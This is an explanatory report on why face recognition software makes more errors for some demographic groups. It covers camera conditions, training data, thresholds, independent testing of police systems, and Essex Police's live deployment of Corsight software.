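### Head angle and the age of the photograph

Turning the head hides part of the face and makes recognisers miss more matches. With the weakest of the four recognisers that Hurtik and Sochor used for their main results, the equal-error rate on uncompressed pictures rose from 0.00% for frontal faces to 0.67% for profiles. They compared profiles with other profiles, but a detective usually has to compare a turned face with a frontal custody photograph, which is harder.

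A fixed camera creates a similar problem with height. If a kiosk's camera is 1.6 metres above the floor and people stand one metre away, it films someone whose eyes are at 1.8 metres from about 11 degrees below, and someone whose eyes are at 1.4 metres from about 11 degrees above. NIST also lists this among the causes of misses. Sirotin and Vemury found lower scores for taller people in some systems and suggested adjusting the camera's position. A ceiling camera films everyone from above, so the shop would do better with one near head height.

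Old reference photographs also increase misses, and not only for the growing teenagers in Grother's results. When Sirotin and Vemury used reference photographs from earlier days, sex affected the scores in 46% of combinations, with men scoring higher. With good photographs from the same day, that share fell by more than half. Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023) reports that researchers in a later DHS study of 158 combinations suspected that women change their styling more often. Glasses caused difficulty in 96% of that study's combinations.

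### Faces that the software never finds

*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two camera kiosks for travellers on 624 volunteers. System A failed to get a usable photograph of 0.32% of them, and System B of 7.05%. After allowing for age, glasses and head coverings, the researchers estimated System B's failure rate at 0.45% for people with the lightest skin and 8.03% for those with the darkest.

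System B used a detector from OpenCV, a free software library. To test whether the detector was the cause, the researchers ran it and two other free detectors on System A's photographs and on carefully taken portraits of the same volunteers.

| Detector | Faces missed on portraits | Faces missed on kiosk photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV (older method) | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib (older method) | 0.00% | 4.02% |
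| Neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On the kiosk photographs, the OpenCV detector's estimated failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. Dlib's estimated rate depended most on height, rising from almost zero for the shortest people to 22.8% for the tallest. A tester with only the portraits would have approved all three detectors. The neural network had no failures on the same kiosk photographs, so a developer can remove this problem by replacing the detector.

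### From passport photographs to CCTV

Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute examined many conditions together in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026). He used image generators to create 4,991 fictional people across 18 ancestry groups, both sexes and five age bands. Each person had a passport photograph and appeared in everyday scenes, such as a shop or a street at night. Geradts degraded copies of these scenes to resemble CCTV stills, with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and simulated video from six types of camera, including ceiling and backlit ones.

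He tested eight recognisers, including a commercial system that forensic examiners use, on 689,484 comparisons. Pairs of different people always had the same ancestry and sex. For each type of image, he set a threshold that gave an overall false match rate of one in 1,000.

On passport photographs, the groups hardly differed. On CCTV stills and video, every system ranked them in much the same way. South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average FMR, and European faces had almost no false matches. The commercial system gave these results:

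| Images | False non-match rate (FNMR) | Group with the highest FMR | Its FMR relative to the average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures of everyday scenes | 13.2% | Afro-Caribbean | 3.7 (1.2–6.8) |
| CCTV stills | 17.1% | Afro-Caribbean | 3.4 (1.6–5.9) |
| Video | 44.0% | Indonesian | 2.5 (1.4–3.7) |

Misses more than tripled between the clear scenes and the video, but the gap in false matches did not grow. That gap was already present in the clear scenes, although the interval around that estimate is wide. Image quality also explained little of the gap in a statistical model of scores for pairs of different people. Adjusting for quality, sex, age and accessories such as glasses only reduced the effect of ancestry from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations.

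The equal results on passport photographs are harder to accept, because NIST finds large gaps on real portraits. They may result from how Geradts built his set. He discarded synthetic people whose passport photographs looked too much like someone else's, which with one generator removed 70% of the West African candidates and 26% of the Northern European ones. This filter removed the pairs most likely to produce false matches on passport photographs, and it removed more candidates from a group for which NIST finds high false match rates. NIST also used a much stricter threshold. The study therefore doesn't give deployers good grounds to conclude that good photographs make the groups equal.

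The gap also matters in court. Forensic laboratories can convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if the images show the same person than if they show two different people. Using the same conversion for everyone overstated the strength of the evidence about twofold for the worst-affected groups and understated it for Europeans. Newer software did not solve the problem, since the recogniser that performed best on CCTV stills had the largest gap between groups on video.

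Geradts acknowledges that his generator made people in non-white groups too similar to one another, and that the gap in likelihood ratios was roughly half as large with a second generator. He also notes that simulated blur and compression only partly reproduce the effects of a real camera. The synthetic people hardly age or change expression, so misses could be more common with real faces.

Geradts therefore repeated parts of the work on real photographs. In two collections with known identities, White faces again had by far the lowest FMR, at 0.13 and 0.17 times the average. The order of the other groups was less stable, with Indian faces having the highest FMR in one collection and African faces in the other. On a third collection, degrading the photographs to CCTV quality raised the ratio between the highest and lowest groups only slightly, from 2.8–3.6 to 3.2–3.9 across seven open systems.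 Geradts did not run the commercial system on degraded real faces, so that system's CCTV and video figures come from synthetic faces.

There is good evidence for the direction of the gap but not for its size. Poor images make the software miss many more people, but they do not seem to be the main reason some groups have more false matches, so better cameras will not remove that difference.

### Correcting the scores

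Geradts also tried to shrink the gap without recording anyone's ethnicity. His method, score normalisation, compares each probe image with a fixed set of other people, in this case 600 synthetic faces. If the probe image resembles many of them, a high score against a suspect means less. One version uses the 100 highest of these 600 scores:

normalised score = (original score − m) / d

Here m is the mean of the 100 scores and d is their standard deviation. Suppose two probe images each score 0.45 against a suspect, and d is 0.05 for both. If m is 0.35 for the first image and 0.25 for the second, their normalised scores are 2 and 4, so the second image is the stronger match.

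On synthetic video, this version cut the ratio between the highest and lowest group FMRs from 33 to 12 and reduced misses from 53% to 30%. On real faces at CCTV quality, it cut the ratio from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3, but in one collection it slightly widened the gap between women and men. On real surveillance images of 130 people, it also made the likelihood ratios unsafe, because 4% to 7% of different-person pairs were wrongly treated as evidence of a match. A simpler version that used all 600 scores kept such errors to 0.5% but closed less of the gap. Adding normalisation changes a system, so the system needs to be tested again afterwards.

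### Automatic quality checks

Software can also grade an image before anyone searches with it. The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 defines an overall quality score and separate measures of properties such as lighting, and a free program called OFIQ calculates them. NIST tests tools that give one score and tools that detect specific defects. In one NIST example, software that detects a head turned by 20 degrees could prompt the person to face forward.

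Such advice helps when someone can retake the photograph, as at a custody desk. With footage that can't be retaken, such as a doorbell recording, a low score can only warn the operator that the search may fail, or stop the search. The scores are also imperfect. They are getting better at predicting recognition failures, but only gradually, according to Biometric Update's September 2025 report *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*.

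A quality check can itself score demographic groups differently. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, ran OFIQ on four collections of photographs. The overall score showed no noticeable difference by age, sex or skin tone, but two of the separate measures, average brightness and the range between dark and light, were lower for darker skin. A deployer that rejects images below a fixed brightness would therefore turn away dark-skinned people more often, including some whose photographs would have matched.

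*Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) notes that a draft of the standard said quality algorithms should be insensitive to skin tone, and it proposes measuring exposure on the white of the eye. Until such methods are common, a deployer can use the overall score and count rejections separately for each group.

A system's default settings can reject images without the user noticing. By default, the commercial system in Geradts's study ignored faces whose eyes were too close together in the picture. It failed on 22% of the images, mostly small faces from CCTV and video. Lowering the minimum distance between the eyes reduced the failure rate to 3.3%.

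The detector settings can greatly change a test result. Suppose a tester has 1,000 probe images of people who are in the database. The detector drops 220 images, and the system misses 78 of the other 780. The tester could report a miss rate of 10% by leaving out the dropped images. Including them raises the rate to nearly 30% (298 of 1,000). A buyer should ask for the detector settings and the number of images dropped from each group.

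### Sampling a deployer's own images

A deployer can find out which lighting, distance, blur and pose conditions apply to it before paying for an accuracy test. This requires someone to review a few hundred images patiently.

1. **Draw the images at random.** The shop takes the same number of frames from each camera at each part of the day, over several weeks, including dark afternoons and low sun. A detective unit takes its most recent probe images, including those that operators thought too poor to search. Nobody picks out good examples.

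2. **Mark the faces by hand.** Two people mark every face they can see, and then the software runs on the same frames at the settings it will have in use. The faces it fails to find stay in the sample.

3. **Measure each face.** The record for each face should include the pixels between the eyes, the brightness of the skin, the blur, the head angle, any glasses or head covering, and the file's format and size. OFIQ can supply some of this. The deployer also notes the age, size and quality of the reference photographs.

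4. **Use volunteers to compare groups.** Estimates of skin tone from photographs are unreliable, because they vary from one picture of a person to the next. In the work behind *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), researchers photographed 345 people on nine devices, asked them their race and measured their skin with an instrument. With the same people in front of every device, differences between devices cannot come from differences between people. The shop can copy this design by asking volunteers of different heights and skin tones to walk through its entrance at several times of day. IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the DHS test site, says that a full test typically needs hundreds of volunteers and that photographs collected from the web are generally unsuitable. A smaller group is enough to reveal a badly placed camera.

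5. **Compare the sample with the developer's test.** Suppose 120 of the shop's 400 sampled faces have fewer than 20 pixels between the eyes, and the developer tested no faces that small. The developer's error rates then do not cover 30% of the faces the shop will scan.

6. **Fix the cameras and sample again.** The shop might lower a camera, light the faces from the front and narrow the view to the doorway. If the second sample still contains many faces that are too dark or too small, the shop needs an accuracy test on such faces, or a rule against searching with them.

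## Finding why groups differ and what can be corrected

Better cameras will reduce the shop's misses, but one group of customers may still get several times as many false matches as another. The remedy depends on the cause. A deployer can change the lighting and the stored photographs, but only the developer can retrain the network. If the gap comes from wrong names in the test data, correcting those names removes it.

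### Too few faces in the training data

A network trained on few faces from one group may not learn what distinguishes that group's members from each other. The Federation of American Scientists describes an extreme case in which a network trained on only one Black person would probably associate dark skin with that individual and would learn nothing that distinguishes one Black person from another. It would then give images of different Black people high similarity scores, which cause false matches. Several Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which fits this explanation.

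If under-representation in training data fully explained the accuracy gaps between groups, training on equal numbers from each group would close them. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested this for sex in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* They trained a network 42 times, varying the training photographs, the training method and the share of women. The table shows how their most accurate combination performed on mugshot-style photographs. Each figure is the share of true matches that the network found at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000.

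| Women in training data | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 99.81% | 97.88% |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 99.78% | 98.58% |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 99.72% | 98.44% |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 99.43% | 98.85% |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | 94.79% | 98.35% |

Training data matters, since a network trained only on women did much worse on men. But a network trained on equal numbers of women and men still missed White women more than three times as often as White men (2.55% against 0.76%). The gap was smallest with three women to every man in the training data, but neither White women nor White men had their best results with that mix.

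Balancing the training data by deletion can also reduce accuracy. The full collection had 59,563 men and 22,499 women. Discarding men until the numbers were equal raised misses among White women from 0.61% to 0.91%, because the network had fewer faces to learn from. An older training method did gain from balancing, though it was much less accurate either way.

The evidence on ethnicity is mixed. Linghu and colleagues, in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained one network on equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and White people and another on a larger, unbalanced collection. On one test set, the Gini coefficient of the false match rates, which is 0 when all groups are equal, was 0.64 for both networks. On another, it was 0.44 with balanced training and 0.82 without. The second result deserves more weight because several very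 different methods had identical coefficients on the first set, which suggests that those values depend on a few false matches. However, balanced training left a wider gap between groups in missed matches on both sets.

Training on equal numbers of people from each group does not give equal errors, for several reasons. Groups of the same size can still differ in variety and in how they were photographed. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) found that a dataset with the same number of people per ethnic group is not necessarily balanced, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that Asian and Indian faces appear larger than others in the balanced collection that Linghu and colleagues used. Balancing also mostly improves a group's average similarity score between strangers, whereas false matches come from the few highest scores. Other causes lie outside the training data.

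### Strangers who share sex and ancestry

People of the same sex and ancestry share some facial features, and recognition software uses those features. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, ran five commercial face algorithms and one iris algorithm on 333 volunteers. All five face algorithms gave higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers of the same sex and race, but the iris algorithm did not. Grouping by sex and race accounted for 6% to 14% of the variation in the face algorithms' scores and less than 2% in the iris algorithm's.

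The researchers then removed the patterns in the scores that followed sex and race. Strangers from the same group then scored more like other strangers, but the scores of true pairs and of strangers also moved closer together, so the features do help recognition. Howard and colleagues considered this loss of separation modest, but they had only adjusted average scores for those 333 people, which is much less than building software that ignores the features.

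This effect explains why most false matches pair people from the same group, but not why the software confuses two Ghanaian women more often than two Polish women. NIST attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity. But how similar two faces look to the software depends on what it has learned to measure, and Paravision's low false positive rates in every group show that anatomy does not make high rates inevitable.

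Simple face measurements explain little of the difference between men and women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of experiments at two US universities, reports that men's faces vary more in height than women's, which might make men easier to tell apart. The researchers removed the longest and shortest male faces until the variation was nearly equal, but the gap between men and women in the scores for pairs of different people remained. Matching men and women on the ratio of face width to height made no noticeable difference either.

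### Hair, beards and make-up

Hair that covers part of the face gives the software less to compare, so it misses more true matches. Beards reduce false matches among men, because a bearded man and a clean-shaven man look less alike than two clean-shaven men.

The 2023 review describes an experiment from *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021). In most of the women's mugshot-style pictures, the visible face filled 25% to 45% of the image, compared with 45% to 70% for men. When the researchers selected and masked pictures so that both sexes showed about the same area of face, Black and White women had no more misses than men but still had more false matches.

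In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022), Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues also accounted for beards and baldness. They dropped every picture that their software labelled as showing either, then paired each woman's picture with one of a man whose hair covered nearly the same part of the image. The gap between the sexes in similarity scores almost vanished for pictures of the same person. For pictures of different people, it fell from 0.51 to 0.13 standard deviations among Black people, but only from 0.25 to 0.19 among White people.

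Those figures describe whole distributions, so they don't show what happened to the highest scores. The selection also left only 684 pictures each of White men and White women, and the beard detector wrongly flagged 68 of 100 clean-shaven Black men as bearded. The evidence on make-up is weaker still. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* lists it as a cause, but Bhatta and colleagues cite earlier work in which balancing make-up, head angle, expression and hair over the forehead did not equalise the results.

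Selecting pictures this way can explain a gap in accuracy between groups, but it doesn't make recognition more accurate for a woman whose hair covers her cheeks as she walks into the shop.

### Skin tone or ancestry

A test described in the 2023 review found little evidence that darker skin causes false matches, although news reports have often stated that errors increase as skin gets darker. The test used only photographs of African-American men, so that sex and broad ancestry stayed the same. The researchers selected pairs of strangers whose scores were high enough to cause false matches, along with other pairs from the middle of the range, and asked observers to rate everyone's skin on a six-point scale. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have been darker, but the ratings hardly differed, even after the researchers corrected the colours and repeated the exercise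 with more observers.

*Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) also reports that pairs of strangers with high similarity scores were more likely to share a skin tone, whether it was dark or not. Almost none of the men had skin in the two lightest categories, so the experiment cannot rule out a difference between very fair and very dark skin.

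*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* cites a study in which poor photography of darker skin explained African-American volunteers' extra misses better than race did, though only with some cameras. Better lighting is therefore a sensible way to reduce a gap in misses, but a gap in false matches that persists on well-lit portraits needs a change to the software.

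### Wrong names and duplicate people

Suppose a test compares a million pairs of photos labeled as different people in each of two groups, and the software falsely matches ten pairs in each. If another 40 pairs in one group actually show the same person listed under two names, good software will match those too. The test will then count 50 false matches in that group and 10 in the other, a fivefold gap caused entirely by the labeling errors.

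The opposite mistake, filing two people as one, creates false misses. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found this had happened with pictures of two actresses, Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones. Such errors distort comparisons between groups when they are more common in one group than another.

A few duplicate images can badly distort the results of a test that allows very few false matches. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, examined a public collection of 93,431 supposed identities, in which one picture appeared under two names and so received a perfect match score. Duplicates had forced the threshold up, and removing them cut the miss rate from 72% to 3.6% at a false match rate of one in ten million. At one in a million, the miss rate fell only from 1.38% to 1.24%. The study did not compare demographic groups.

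### Retraining the software

Developers can add more varied faces, including artificial ones, to the training data. *SynthFaces* (2026) trained a recogniser on a balanced set of synthetic people and compared it with one trained on another synthetic set. The comparison used a ratio where 1 means that racial groups have equal miss rates. Over five test sets, the recogniser trained on the balanced set averaged 1.10 and the other averaged 1.53, but the first was less accurate overall.

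Another approach changes what the network tries to achieve in training. The usual method pulls each photograph towards the average for that person and away from the averages for other people. Linghu and colleagues added a penalty based on direct comparisons between photographs. Simplified to one true pair with score p, it is:

penalty = −log [ e^(64p) / (e^(64p) + Σ e^(64n)) ]

The sum runs over the scores n of the ten most similar strangers from the same ethnic group. Because the scores appear in exponents, a stranger scoring 0.5 counts about 360,000 times as much as one scoring 0.3. The pairs most likely to cause false matches therefore affect the network's training the most.

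In a larger network trained on balanced data, this method cut the Gini coefficient of the false match rates from 0.64 to 0.34 on the more informative test set and raised the share of true matches found from 78.0% to 79.9%. In a smaller network, the coefficient fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. Training took less than 1% longer. Only the developer needs ethnicity labels, for the training photographs. Another method, MixFairFace, also narrowed the gap in the larger network, but on a harder public benchmark it found 80.6% of true matches, against 91.7% with ordinary training. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rates before and after any "debiasing", measured on the same images and at the same overall false match rate.

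The results for sex are discouraging for deployers who want to retrain a system for the population they expect. In an experiment by Albiero and colleagues, training only on women barely improved accuracy for White women, and accuracy for Black women was higher when a quarter of the training faces were men. Adding local faces to a broad training set looks safer than training on local faces alone.

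If the shop gives the developer photographs for retraining, it must test the retrained network on people who are not in those photographs. Dai and colleagues audited a trained network's test set and removed everyone flagged as also appearing in the training data. At a false match rate of one in a million, misses rose from 1.4% to 19.1%. Removing the same number of people at random did not cause a similar rise.

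### A separate threshold for each group

A deployer can change thresholds without retraining the model. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) provides the best argument for setting them by group. One recogniser separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs about equally well for African-American and White people, by 6.69 and 6.59 standard deviations respectively. The problem was that one group's scores were higher on the scale, as with the invented Groups A and B.

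Separate thresholds of 0.50 for Group A and 0.55 for Group B give both groups the same FMR (0.003%) and the same miss rate (4.8%). In a hypothetical Group C, scores between strangers are 0.05 higher than in Group A, but scores for true pairs are the same.

| Threshold | Group A, FMR | Group C, FMR | Group A, misses | Group C, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for both | 0.003% | 0.023% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
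| 0.50 for A, 0.55 for C | 0.003% | 0.003% | 4.8% | 10.6% |
| 0.55 for both | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Separate thresholds for each group equalise false matches but more than double Group C's misses. Women may fare worse than Group C, because in the mugshot-style photographs their scores were higher between strangers and lower for true pairs. Raising their threshold would widen an existing gap in misses.

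The system also needs a record of each person's group. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024) proposes a method that uses the group recorded when a person is added to the database and needs no label for the probe image. A custody database may hold that record, but a shop's watchlist probably does not, and no single group's setting fits people of mixed heritage.

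Guessing a person's group from their face introduces new errors. If software mistook one in ten members of Group C for Group A and applied Group A's lower threshold to them, Group C's FMR would be about 60% above its target. Real software can make this mistake much more often. When Geradts tried to sort a public collection of real faces by ethnicity, his classifier was right only 54% of the time, and he abandoned the attempt.

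*Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization* (2020) describes a method that avoids demographic labels by setting thresholds for clusters of similar-looking faces. When Linghu and colleagues tried this method, the Gini coefficient of the false match rates did not change.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone are special categories of data, and a deployer needs a specific legal basis to process them. Yet the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, which is hard without recording people's groups. Testing volunteers who state their own ethnicity is much easier to defend than having a camera classify every passer-by. Discrimination law may also forbid thresholds that depend on race or sex, even when the aim is equal error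 rates.

Separate thresholds are a poor choice for most deployers. They suit a database with reliable records and groups that behave like A and B, but a live camera at a shop entrance has neither. The shop would do better to choose software with a smaller gap between groups and set one threshold with the worst-affected group in mind.

### Tracing a gap to its source

The most reliable way to find why accuracy differs between groups is to change one thing at a time, by photographing the same volunteers with another camera, running the same photographs through another algorithm, or checking by eye whether the photographs that produced errors were labeled with the right names.

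| Symptom | Likely source | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One group has more misses at one entrance but not at another | Camera | Photograph the same volunteers at both entrances, then fix the light or the camera height |
| False matches cluster among faces that are all too dark or all too bright | Camera | Correct the exposure and repeat the comparisons |
| Misses are common where hair covers the face, whichever camera took the picture | Appearance, which limits what the algorithm can compare | Add a reference photograph with the current hairstyle |
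| One group has more false matches even on well-lit portraits with verified names | Algorithm | Run another algorithm on the same portraits; if its gap is smaller, ask for retraining or change supplier |
| A few names account for most of a group's false matches, with scores close to the maximum | Test data | Look for one person listed under two names |
| Several good algorithms all "miss" the same pairs of clear photographs | Test data | Look for two people filed under one name |
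| People from one country have far more false matches than people from its neighbour | Test data or camera | Check the names, then compare how each country's photographs were taken |
| Results are excellent in the developer's test and poor on new people in similar photographs | Test data | Ask whether anyone in the test was also in the training data |

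## Testing the system in the conditions where it will be used

A deployer that has chosen its software and corrected its cameras still doesn't know how well the two work together. Results for the developer Corsight show how much conditions can matter. *Equality impact assessment*, an Essex Police document (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026), reports that Corsight's software scored 99.8% for matching volunteers correctly in a 2022 trial run by the US Department of Homeland Security. On recorded video of streets in London and Cardiff, it recognised 89% of the people it was meant to find. In a field test in Chelmsford, it recognised about half. Different software versions may account for some of the drop, but the settings also differed.

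### What each kind of test can measure

A test on stored images runs the software on photographs or video collected earlier. The tester knows who is in each picture, can compare rival products on the same material, and can repeat the test after every update. The results are much less informative about how the software will perform on images from other cameras.

In a staged test, volunteers walk past the deployer's own cameras, some with their photographs on the watchlist and some without. The tester knows who walked past, so they can count misses as well as false alerts. But volunteers cost money, so tests rarely include enough of them to measure uncommon errors. Volunteers may also cooperate more than the public does.

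Only real operations combine the deployer's watchlist, crowds and staff, but they record only alerts. When the software misses someone on the watchlist, nobody learns that the person was there, so operational statistics cannot provide a miss rate. A tester can measure it by putting volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and sending the volunteers through a real deployment.

### How the National Physical Laboratory tests police software

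Much of the independent evidence on British police software comes from one collection of faces, which dates from 2022. The National Physical Laboratory first used it to test software from the developer NEC. The laboratory has since tested Idemia's and Corsight's software on the same collection, and the algorithm in the Police National Database on a similar one.

The collection contains images of 401 people aged 12 to 76, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The probe images are custody-style portraits in even indoor light, phone pictures like those an officer might take in the street, snapshots from an ordinary digital camera, and selfies. The laboratory fills out the database with about 180,000 real custody photographs of some 116,000 people, about 30,000 for each combination of sex and Asian, Black or White ethnicity. It measures misses when a volunteer's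 own portrait is in the database and false positives when that portrait has been removed.

For live use, the laboratory has video from five real deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. Volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times each, for a total of 3,988 walks, among a crowd of roughly 132,000 people. The organisers asked them to walk normally but not to look down at their phones. All five days were sunny, and the volunteers' watchlist portraits were taken on the same day as their walks.

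The laboratory calls a system equitable if any one of three conditions holds:

- results do not vary between demographic groups;
- they vary, but not by a statistically significant amount;
- they vary by an amount that is inconsequential for the people affected, at the settings in actual use.

Under the laboratory's Corsight report, any statistically significant variation between demographic groups must be inconsequential for a system to count as equitable. For live use, the laboratory takes its benchmark from College of Policing guidance, which suggests a false positive identification rate (FPIR) below one in 1,000. A system can therefore count as equitable even if one group gets many times as many false alerts as another, provided the worst-affected group's rate stays below the benchmark. It can also pass because the test was too small to detect a difference.

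### Idemia's perfect score

The Home Office has chosen Idemia's software for a new national police service, mainly for retrospective searches. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the right person ranked first in all 3,513 searches for people whose photos were in the database. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong candidate was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no misses and no false positives for any group.

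Because there were no errors to compare, the laboratory also set thresholds too low and too high on purpose to see which groups' errors appeared first.

| Group | FPIR at a threshold of 2,010 | Share of true matches found at 7,727 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 5.9% | 96.7% |
| Asian men | 6.7% | 98.3% |
| Black women | 9.1% | 90.2% |
| Black men | 3.6% | 95.3% |
| White women | 3.2% | 94.3% |
| White men | 3.8% | 96.0% |

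Black women had the most errors of both kinds. The differences in true matches were statistically significant, but the differences in false positives across the six groups fell just short of significance. When the laboratory weighted its low-threshold searches so that every group counted equally, Black women made up 29% of the wrong candidates and White men 8%.

The perfect score applies to good pictures. The photographers retook blurred phone shots, and every face had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Real searches will often use worse pictures. The Home Office promises in its *Summary* (2025) to base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results "and other available sources", and to monitor the service in use. The laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality. The detective unit with night-time doorbell footage has no evidence yet that a setting such as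 3,500 is safe for it. A database as large as the Police National Database would also give each search about 90 times as many chances of a false match as the test did.

### What a few hundred people can show

If a system's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it makes no false match in n independent searches is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that wrongly flags one person in 100 has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 searches without a false match. A tester who sees no false matches in 300 searches can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n searches without a false match is 3/n, so a tester needs about 3,000 such searches for each group to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

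Few deployers can recruit that many people. The National Physical Laboratory gets more information from each volunteer by using a watchlist far larger than any police force has used, which produces more false alerts. It then scales the false alert rate down for smaller watchlists. Corsight's FPIR was 0.17% against 180,000 faces at a threshold of 55, which implies about one in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 and one in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. The scaling is valid only if false alerts rise in proportion to the size of the watchlist, which is not true of every algorithm.

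Repeated images of one person add less information than their number suggests. A volunteer who resembles someone on the watchlist will probably do so on every walk. If each person contributes m images, and the results for any two of them have a correlation of r, then

effective number of searches = total searches / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Sixty women who each walk past ten times make 600 searches. If the results for the same woman have a correlation of 0.5, these searches give about as much information as 109 independent ones. The laboratory therefore calculates a rate for each person and compares these rates between people, rather than comparing individual walks.

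In the Corsight results, the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from only three people. The group rates imply that one Black woman caused five of them.

| Threshold | True matches found | False alerts | People falsely matched | FPIR, Black volunteers | FPIR, White volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0% |
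| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The laboratory found a statistically significant difference in false alerts between demographic groups at thresholds of 50 and below, but not at 55 or 60. It therefore judged the software equitable at 55. At 50, it judged the software equitable with a watchlist of 1,800 faces but not with one of 18,000, because Black women's expected false positive identification rate would then be about one in 375.

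The table gives no evidence that the gap closes between thresholds of 50 and 55. Black volunteers had the higher rate at every threshold that produced any false alerts, but at 55 there were too few alerts to show that the difference was statistically significant. "No statistically significant difference" means that chance could plausibly have produced a gap of the size observed, not that the groups are equal.

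The same caution applies to correct recognition. At 55, the software recognised 90.8% of Black volunteers and 87.6% of White ones. Given the standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about one percentage point in White people's favour to seven in Black people's. Location may also explain part of the difference, since more Black volunteers than usual attended on the day at Piccadilly Circus when the software did best. Recognition ranged from 84% to 93% across the five deployments. This variation was statistically significant and slightly larger than the variation between demographic groups.

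### Essex Police and the Cambridge field test

Essex Police began using Corsight's software on the street in August 2024. The force's early evidence on bias came largely from the supplier and included a 2022 NIST result in which false match rates for Black and White men and women ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0011. The rate for Black women was 2.2 times the rate for White women. This disparity looks negligible when expressed as the difference between the highest and lowest rates, which Ashby and colleagues calculate as 0.0006.

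The force also ran its own trial in July 2024, with police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and recorded no false positives at a threshold of 45. Ashby and colleagues do not say how many officers took part, so the absence of false positives means little.

Essex had also said that a threshold of "0.6 or above" would equalise false positives. Critics led by the privacy group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. A threshold on NEC's scale cannot simply be carried over to Corsight's. Essex held a trial in July, but it began deploying the software before anyone had independently tested it on Essex streets. Big Brother Watch later accused the force of deploying a system it "had not even tested", which overlooks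 the July trial.

The first recorded false alert came in Southend in October 2024, when the software scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322. Somebody had loaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. When the force replayed the footage with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40, the system flagged four more people. They appeared to be on the watchlist, although officers could not be certain, so the system had probably missed them at the higher threshold.

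Three more false alerts followed between 18 and 26 August 2025. One came from a watchlist image of only 1.9 kilobytes, and another scored 55.19, just over the threshold. The third scored 75.46 and came from a large file, a side-on picture of a missing child. No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61, but that test used frontal portraits for its volunteers and police custody photographs as filler, while a real watchlist also contains whatever pictures families can find.

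Essex stopped deployments on 26 August. It raised the minimum size of a face in the live video from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum of 100 pixels for watchlist pictures. These changes deal with small images but would not by themselves exclude a large picture taken from the side.

By then, University of Cambridge researchers had carried out a field test for Essex Police. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers sent 188 actors past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. The software recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. Ashby and colleagues estimate that, out of 100 Black people and 100 White people, it would recognise about ten more of the Black people.

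The Cambridge test found about half of the people and the laboratory test found 89%, although both used the same threshold of 55. The laboratory test had sunny days, same-day portraits and different cameras, while the Cambridge test took place in February. The results do not show which of these differences mattered, but the Cambridge figure is more relevant to a force planning winter deployments in Essex.

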